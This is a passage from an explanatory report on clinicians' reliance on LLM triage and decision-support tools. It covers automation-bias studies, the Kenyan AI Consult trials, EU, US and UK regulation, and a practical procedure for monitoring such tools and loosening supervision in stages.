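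An explanation from the tool does not reliably protect clinicians from bad advice. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the suggested diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. A service should therefore not assume that showing an LLM's rationale beside its triage code makes the clinician's check more effective.

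A warning that is specific to the case may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, produced by three LLMs from different developers. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

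The result is encouraging, but the trial does not separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. Planted errors are probably easier for other models to spot than errors a model makes on its own. In the psychiatric vignette test, seven of the 15 chatbots underrated the same patient with severe panic disorder, so a traffic light built from three of those seven could have shown green for that wrong rating.

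A tool could instead give no advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduces the overall harm from automation bias but increases false negatives. A triage service using this design would need to have a clinician read the cases without advice in full.

### Colour-coded warnings in Kenyan clinics

The largest body of evidence on LLMs advising clinicians during real appointments comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, covers general medicine, not mental health triage. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and one year of supervised practice.

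AI Consult uses both kinds of alert that Vanderbilt compared. Whenever the clinician finishes a field of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave their decision unchanged.

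Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from rated the notes from a sample of visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, but they agreed only modestly about what counted as an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, and several of its employees worked on it.

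Installing the software alone did not produce these gains. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, about the same as among clinicians who could not see the warnings. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20%, while it stayed at 40% among clinicians who could not see the warnings. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 12.7% afterwards.

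The clinicians with the tool also had longer visits, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without it. Korom and colleagues found that the extra time went mostly to visits with many warnings, which suggests that clinicians were working through the warnings.

The raters found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that ended with a green tick, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red warning about treatment.

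An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool produced several red warnings that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician ignored the warnings or never saw them, because the warnings did not display reliably early in the rollout. They found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering a missed diagnosis or a harmful prescription. After adjustment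 for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) is consistent with no effect. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but a smaller benefit remains possible.

The clinicians with the tool did write better notes, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians was more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The panel also examined 1,000 red warnings and what the clinicians did about them:

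- It rated 918 of the warnings as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate.
- Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.
- It judged the clinician's response to be justified in 284 cases and not justified in 716.

In terms of the worked example, Penda's clinicians left many of their own mistakes uncorrected. Penda added no incentives to use the tool during this trial, whereas the earlier gains followed weeks of coaching. This difference is a reason to include coaching and monitoring in a tool's cost. Agweyu and colleagues also point out that Penda already audits its clinicians regularly, which leaves less room for improvement than in a weaker service.

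The results apply only partly to mental health. About 13% of the patients had a neurological or psychiatric diagnosis, and the trial gives no separate results for them. It also excluded people who needed immediate emergency treatment and those who lacked the mental capacity to consent, two groups that are very important in psychiatric triage.

### How much a human check protects patients

Clinicians in these studies both followed bad advice and ignored good advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports the first problem alongside a gain in accuracy. It is not settled why the balance between the two problems differs across studies. The physicians in Pakistan chose to ask ChatGPT, with time to think and no patient in the room. The Kenyan clinicians got warnings they had not asked for, sometimes after they had already told the patient what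 would happen next. Penda's testers found that clinicians were uncomfortable going back on what they had told patients.

The claim that a human check makes a tool safe assumes that clinicians judge each case as well with the advice as without it. Suppose a tool underrates 10 of 100 urgent referrals, and clinicians would recognise 8 of those 10 on their own. If the advice didn't affect their judgement, the service would miss only 2. If they responded to wrong advice as the radiologists did, they would miss between 5 and 8, depending on their experience. Triage staff may well do better, since the mammogram study was artificial, but a service cannot assume it will miss only 2.

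*The humanitarian AI paradox* warns that automation bias may increase under time pressure, under uncertainty and among non-specialist workers. All three conditions are common on a helpline at night or at an emergency department's front desk. In *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, Chinese nurses had three to five minutes to triage each patient. They understood what AI triage could do and where it might go wrong, but were unsure of their own responsibilities when using it. A nurse who doesn't know whether the job includes overruling the software will probably overrule it less often.

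There is much less direct evidence on triage nurses and psychiatric staff than on physicians. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* estimates how accurate a tool would need to be for nurses to use it safely, but from simulations rather than observations of nurses at work. Limbic's test with 40 clinicians involved mental health assessment, but the company was testing its own product.

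A service could collect better evidence itself before a tool goes live. Its triage staff could rate a set of old referrals with and without the tool's advice. The set would include some referrals that the tool had got wrong and a larger number that it had got right. Using the tool's real errors avoids the weakness of planted ones, and keeping them rare makes the test more like an ordinary shift. The results would show how many of the tool's errors staff catch and how many correct judgements they abandon after seeing its advice.

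## What human oversight requires

Regulators in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom deal mainly with a tool's maker, deciding which tools need review before sale and what the maker must tell users. Services must largely work out for themselves who reads each flag, how quickly, and how to find people the tool missed.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that classifies emergency calls. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, gives examples such as a chatbot that judges the severity and urgency of chats with an emergency mental health service and a tool that ranks patients in an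 emergency department.

The European Commission reasons that a system's classification depends on what its maker intends it to do, so adding a clinician does not take a tool off the high-risk list. Software that alerts a call-taker to life-threatening calls in the queue is therefore high-risk, even though the call-taker makes the decision. Makers can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. The Commission's *Essential Services*, a web page of examples, applies the same exemption to public benefits.

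| Tool | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that rates the urgency of crisis chats | High-risk | It does the first emergency triage |
| Software that spots life-threatening calls in a queue | High-risk | It classifies the calls |
| Software that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | Not listed | It does not evaluate the call |
| Software that schedules medical appointments | Not listed | It does not deal with emergencies |
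| Software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits | Listed but exempt | The official must still review the information in the reports |

If a keyword filter and an LLM together influence the decision about a patient, the Commission would treat them as one system, so splitting a tool into parts doesn't help the maker either.

Triage outside emergencies is harder to classify, and the Commission gives no example that settles it. Annex III also covers software that evaluates whether someone is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare. Under that entry, the Commission counts software that prioritises scarce home-care hours as high-risk, but not software that only suggests which body should assess an application. By analogy, a model like Oxford's, which only picks a specialist team, would probably not be covered, but one that ranked referrals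 by urgency for an overloaded public service might be.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias but requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. Despite their training, the physicians in Pakistan did much worse when an LLM's output contained errors, so a service could meet this requirement and still have staff who follow bad advice.

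Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, report serious incidents, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. For uses in Annex III, it must tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. The requirement for authority matters in triage because a nurse who doubts a rating needs to know that overruling it is part of the job.

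None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices.

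Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case (datalawgy, *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). A private clinic that installs a triage tool in November 2027 may therefore remain exempt for years. Replacing the tool's LLM could end that exemption, because a new model can change the tool's behaviour more than a new screen layout would.

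Under the omnibus, organisations also need only take measures to help their staff learn about AI, whereas before they had to ensure that staff understood it well enough. Organisations that use high-risk systems, not just their makers, may now process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A hospital could use that permission to check whether its tool under-triages patients from particular ethnic groups.

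Many triage tools are also medical devices. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it before sale. Because of this requirement, the AI Act classes these tools as high-risk, and the later deadline applies to them. Other emergency triage tools are high-risk under the Act's Annex III and must meet the earlier deadline.

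None of the Commission's examples of non-device tools performs clinical assessment or diagnosis. An LLM that reads a patient's account and suggests an urgency code arguably assesses the patient, so many of the tools in earlier sections would probably take the device route. The omnibus lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law already gives equal protection. The European Parliament's health committee has also backed a revised version of the Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform device law, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

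### The United States

In 2016 Congress took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and so out of the hands of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January, explains how it applies the law. The guidance is not binding. Software is exempt only if it passes four tests:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
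2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, notes or clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

A tool that reads messages or referral letters should pass the first two tests easily, but one that analyses sound would have trouble. At a public meeting in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official considered software that analyses a patient's voice to make mental health recommendations. Such software would probably fail both tests, even if a published study supported it. A hotline system that detects a trembling voice would therefore probably be a device, while one that reads only the transcript might not be.

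The third test rules out tools that advise patients or carers. A tool for the trained volunteers who staff some crisis lines could also fail if they don't count as health professionals. The test allows software to give professionals a list of options, but not a single specific instruction, which would direct their judgement. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against a tool that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool passes the other tests. Officials extended this policy to single risk scores at the March meeting.

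A triage code is a single output, so a tool that returns one seems to depend on that concession. The concession fits triage awkwardly, because different clinicians often choose neighbouring codes for the same patient. A tool that showed two plausible codes and the facts supporting each would fit the test better, and might also give the clinician more reason to read the case.

### Urgent decisions and the fourth test

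The fourth test is the hardest for triage tools. FDA does not consider that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can pass it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the advice. The agency also argues that urgency makes automation bias worse. Its examples come in pairs that differ mainly in how soon someone must act:

| Not a focus of FDA oversight | Regulated as a device |
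|---|---|
| Predicting future cardiovascular events | Predicting a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Suggesting a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Suggesting one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimating 90-day and one-year risks after a lung transplant | Predicting death in hospital to guide immediate escalation |

FDA also treats software as a device if it searches a patient's information for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. It gives no psychiatric example, but an alert that a patient has just written about taking an overdose looks very similar.

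FDA's January revision moved the rule on urgent decisions from the third test to the fourth. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) argues that the agency's overall approach is unchanged and points out that FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". But one practical effect of the move is that an urgent tool that fails the fourth test cannot use FDA's concession for single recommendations, which covers only software that fails the third.

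In March, officials left some room for exempting software from regulation as a device. Software that predicts harm within 24 hours does not always fail the test for exemption, an alert can pass if the professional has time to consider its basis, and use in an acute care setting does not by itself make software a device. The best argument for exempting a crisis flag is that its evidence is the message itself. A clinician can read a hundred words and judge the flag in less than a minute, even when the patient needs a call within the hour. Checking a risk score drawn from ten years of notes could take longer than the patient can wait. A maker relying on this argument would still be taking a risk, given the sepsis example.

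For a tool to pass the fourth test, FDA recommends that the maker state the tool's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language how the tool works, what data went into it and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the tool should show the relevant facts and identify any missing information. FDA also warns against overloading the clinician, so the most relevant information should come first.

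In one of the agency's examples, a tool ranks depression treatments using a patient's record and a database of studies. The agency considers the tool a device even though the decision is not urgent, because the clinician cannot see the full study reports or which studies best matched the patient.

Officials at the March meeting said LLM tools can pass if they let the professional review the basis for the advice, but did not explain how a tool could do this. This is difficult for a company that builds a triage tool on another firm's model, because it may not know what text the model was trained on. Asking the model to explain its rating doesn't solve the problem, because a sound description of the patient can accompany a wrong rating, as happened in the psychiatric vignette test. A clinician can check an answer more easily if the tool quotes the patient's words beside the line of the local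 protocol it applied.

The FDA may ask a manufacturer for usability tests that show whether clinicians can check a tool's advice, but it has not specified how to run them. A service could produce this kind of evidence by having its staff rate old referrals with and without the tool.

A tool that fails a test is a device but isn't banned. FDA's device rules can apply to it, and for many products these include review before sale.

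### The advisory committee and Illinois

FDA had authorised no AI device for mental health by November 2025. Its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) reports more than 1,200 authorised AI devices, all for other uses, and fewer than twenty authorised digital mental health devices that do not use AI.

FDA's committee of outside experts met on 6 November to discuss devices built on generative AI, which includes LLMs. FDA asked mainly about chatbots that treat depression, but much of the advice in the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) also applies to triage. Members wanted trials to report how often a device misses a safety event, and wanted testing to begin under clinicians' supervision and proceed in steps. After launch, they wanted makers to watch for declining performance and for use beyond the original purpose.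 They did not think AI at the time could reliably detect suicidality without a clinician.

Several exchanges dealt with whether human checks work. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association warned that people often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders cannot overcome automation bias and that regulators may have to limit what the systems are allowed to do. Another member asked how to stop companies from meeting a "human in the loop" requirement with too few staff. Chase Chick, who runs an AI company whose counsellors step in when a user seems at risk, answered that the rules should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users.

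Responsibility for errors remains unresolved. Andrew Trister of Verily, which made the crisis filter tested on invented messages, said that the organisation using a tool usually carries the liability, because technology companies have no equivalent of medical malpractice arrangements. A clinic buying a triage tool would be wise to settle liability in the contract.

Illinois limits what a professional may hand over to AI more than FDA does. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or communicating therapeutically with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation that AI produces. Professionals may still use AI for administration and for support such as preparing notes, if they keep full responsibility for the result.

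The same law forbids professionals who provide therapy from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", which could be a serious obstacle for triage tools. A flag such as "mentions saving up tablets" describes what the patient wrote, but "acutely suicidal" describes the patient's state of mind. It is also unclear whether sorting messages counts as therapy under the law, so an Illinois clinic would need legal advice before using either kind of flag.

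### The United Kingdom

In Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating an illness. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees these devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Makers can declare that their own Class I devices, the lowest class, meet the rules, but an independent approved body must check devices in Class IIa and above. A filter that moves messages containing certain words to the top of an inbox might not be a medical device, whereas software that predicts a patient's diagnosis almost certainly is. Limbic obtained Class IIa certification for its intake chatbot in 2023.

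Two NHS safety standards apply even to software that is not a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that installs the software. Both require a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. Each organisation keeps a hazard log that lists what could go wrong, how likely and serious it is, and what reduces the risk. It then writes a safety case, in which it argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

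Under DCB0160, a service has to consider its own staff and patients, which a manufacturer's certificate cannot cover. For a flagging tool, one hazard might be that a patient writes about an overdose in Polish and the tool does not flag it. In its hazard log, the service would record the cause, the control (perhaps that staff read every message by the end of the day) and the evidence that the control works. NICE's three-year permission for intake assistants depends on a similar control, in which a clinician still assesses every patient.

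### A working procedure

The rules require monitoring, trained overseers and a way to stop the tool, but they don't specify how a triage team should organise its day. The steps below would meet most of these requirements, and each addresses a different way a tool and its users can fail.

| Step | Failure it catches | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial before launch | The tool does not suit local patients | It misses more cases, or raises more false alarms, than the maker reported |
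| Named reader and time limit for each flag | Nobody reads the flag | The flag is still open after its limit |
| Human review of unflagged cases | The tool misses a crisis, or staff stop reading the rest | Urgent cases turn up in the sample, or unread messages get older |
| Logged overrides | Staff accept the advice unchecked, or ignore it | Overrides become much rarer or more common than the silent trial predicted |
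| Recheck after each update | A new version misses cases that the old one caught | Answers change on a fixed set of test cases |
| Fallback | The tool stops working and nobody notices | A test message produces no flag |

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases while triage staff work as usual without seeing its output. The service then compares the tool's ratings with theirs. This catches clinical problems as well as practical ones, such as messages that never reach the tool or codes that do not exist on the local scale. If staff ratings are the only standard, the tool can never appear better than the staff, so a second clinician who knows neither rating should read the cases where the two disagreed and a random sample of the others.

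The trial has to last long enough to include a useful number of urgent cases. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages a month and 1% are urgent. If the tool catches 95 of the 100 urgent messages in the first month, its true sensitivity is probably between 89% and 98%. A service with 1,000 messages a month would see only ten urgent ones. Even if the tool caught all ten, its true sensitivity could be as low as 74%, because a tool with that sensitivity would still catch all ten about 5% of the time. The smaller service would need ten months to see 100 urgent messages, or it could pool its results with other services that use the same tool.

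If the tool flags a message during a silent trial that staff have rated as routine, a clinician outside the triage team should look at it the same day. Leaving a real warning in a research file would be indefensible, and this check doesn't affect the comparison as long as the triage team never sees the flag.

Each shift needs one named person to read the flags and another to receive any flag still open at its time limit. When several people share an alert channel, each may assume that another has dealt with a flag. The clock should start when the patient sends the message, because the patient waits through software delays as well as staff delays.

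The time limit for reading a flag has to leave staff enough time to reach the patient. A code B on the UK triage scale allows four hours for a response. Staff who read the flag within 30 minutes have time to call the patient several times and contact a relative. If nobody reads flags at night, the service should say so on the page where patients write, next to the number of a crisis line that is open then.

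A service can check before launch whether it has enough staff to review the flags. With the flagging tool in the earlier worked example, 10,000 messages a month produce 593 flags. At ten minutes each, these take more than three hours of a clinician's time every day. If the rota has no room for this work, the service doesn't have a human check, even if its policy includes one.

**Unflagged cases.** According to the FDA, automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because nothing prompted them. The second error is the greater danger in an inbox, because a clinician who has dealt with every flagged message may feel that the urgent work is done. Unflagged messages therefore need a deadline too, such as the end of the next working day. Tracking the age of the oldest unread message will show that staff are falling behind before a patient comes to harm.

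The tool may make some urgent patients wait longer than before, because each flagged message that moves up the queue pushes back the others, including the crises the tool missed. When staff find an urgent message among the unflagged ones, they should record how long it had waited, so the service can compare this with waits before the launch. Random samples of unflagged messages also help estimate how many crises the tool misses, if the service pools them over many months.

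For each case, the log should record the tool's output and version, the clinician's decision, the time of each, and a short reason for any override. Agreeing with the tool and overriding it should take the same number of clicks, because a busy clinician will tend to choose whichever is quicker.

The service can compare the override rate with the rate of disagreement in the silent trial. Suppose the tool and the staff disagreed on 15 of every 100 referrals when staff could not see its ratings. If staff override it on only 3 in 100 after launch, they are now accepting about 12 ratings in every 100 that they would previously have disagreed with. Some of these ratings will correct staff mistakes, and others will replace good judgements. Override counts alone would not show which is more common, but a senior clinician can find out by reading a sample of accepted ratings. Reviewers in Kenya had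 to examine the cases before they could judge that most of the clinicians' responses to red warnings were not justified.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping these logs is short, because an inquest or complaint may come much later and the service will then need to show what the clinician saw.

The maker of a triage tool may replace the LLM, change its instructions or edit a keyword list, and any of these updates can alter the tool's ratings. The psychiatric vignette test found that newer versions are not always more accurate. The contract should require the maker to give notice before changing the version. Before switching, the service can run the old and new versions on the same few hundred past cases, including every crisis the tool is known to have missed.

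When a model is updated, the old and new versions should be compared case by case. Even if each version catches 95 of 100 urgent cases, the new one could miss five patients whom the old one caught. Those five may have something in common, such as being elderly or having a relative write for them. In the United States, a device maker can agree with the FDA in advance on a plan that sets out which changes it may make and how it will test them.

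Performance can also decline when the tool stays the same, for example if a new referral form moves the risk information to a page that the tool doesn't read. Counting flags each week is an easy way to spot such problems. The service above would expect about 140 a week, and chance alone would rarely take the count below about 105 or above about 175. Real inboxes vary more than this calculation assumes, so the silent trial is a better guide to the normal range. A sudden fall to 80 would still be a good reason to call the maker.

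Staff may mistake a broken flagging tool for a quiet day, because no flags appear in either case. To catch failures, the service can send an invented crisis message through the system every hour and alert staff if it isn't flagged. The model's content filter may also block some of the most serious messages, so any message the tool does not rate should go straight to a person.

Staff need a method of triage for when the tool is switched off. For an inbox, they could run a keyword search and then read messages in order of arrival, with extra people on the rota. The team should practise this a few times a year, partly to learn how many extra people it takes. A clinician with the authority to switch the tool off without asking a manager should be on duty whenever it runs.

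### Loosening supervision in stages

A service cannot double-check every case indefinitely, so it needs a rule for when to reduce supervision. One option is to reduce it after a fixed number of patients. For example, if a regulator let an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, a physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

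Reviewing an AI's decisions a few days later could be reasonable if the AI could choose only from a short list of skin creams. A mistake would usually be visible and the patient could stop using the cream, so the review could still correct the treatment. In mental health triage, the AI could miss a suicide plan, and a review a few days later may be too late.

If physicians found no errors in 500 prescriptions, the true error rate would probably be below 0.6%. The same sample size would not be enough for mental health triage, where urgent cases can be rare. If 1% of messages are urgent, 100 messages would contain one urgent case on average, with a 37% chance of containing none, and 500 would contain only about five. A triage service should therefore base its sample size on the number of urgent cases rather than patients. Reaching 100 urgent cases would take around 10,000 messages.

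A triage service could start by having clinicians record their own rating before they see the tool's. After 100 urgent cases, they could see the tool's rating alongside the case, while a second clinician reviews the same day any case that both the tool and the first clinician rated as routine. After another 100 urgent cases, the second clinician could review only a weekly sample of those routine cases. The sample should include more of the patients whom such tools tend to underrate, such as people who cannot look after themselves but have no suicide plan. A purely random sample of 50 messages would contain no urgent case in about 60% of weeks.

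In this scheme, the service relaxes only the second check, and a clinician still reads every case. The service also needs a rule for going back a stage if the tool and the clinician both miss a clear emergency, or if it adopts a new version of the model, because the earlier results came from the old one.
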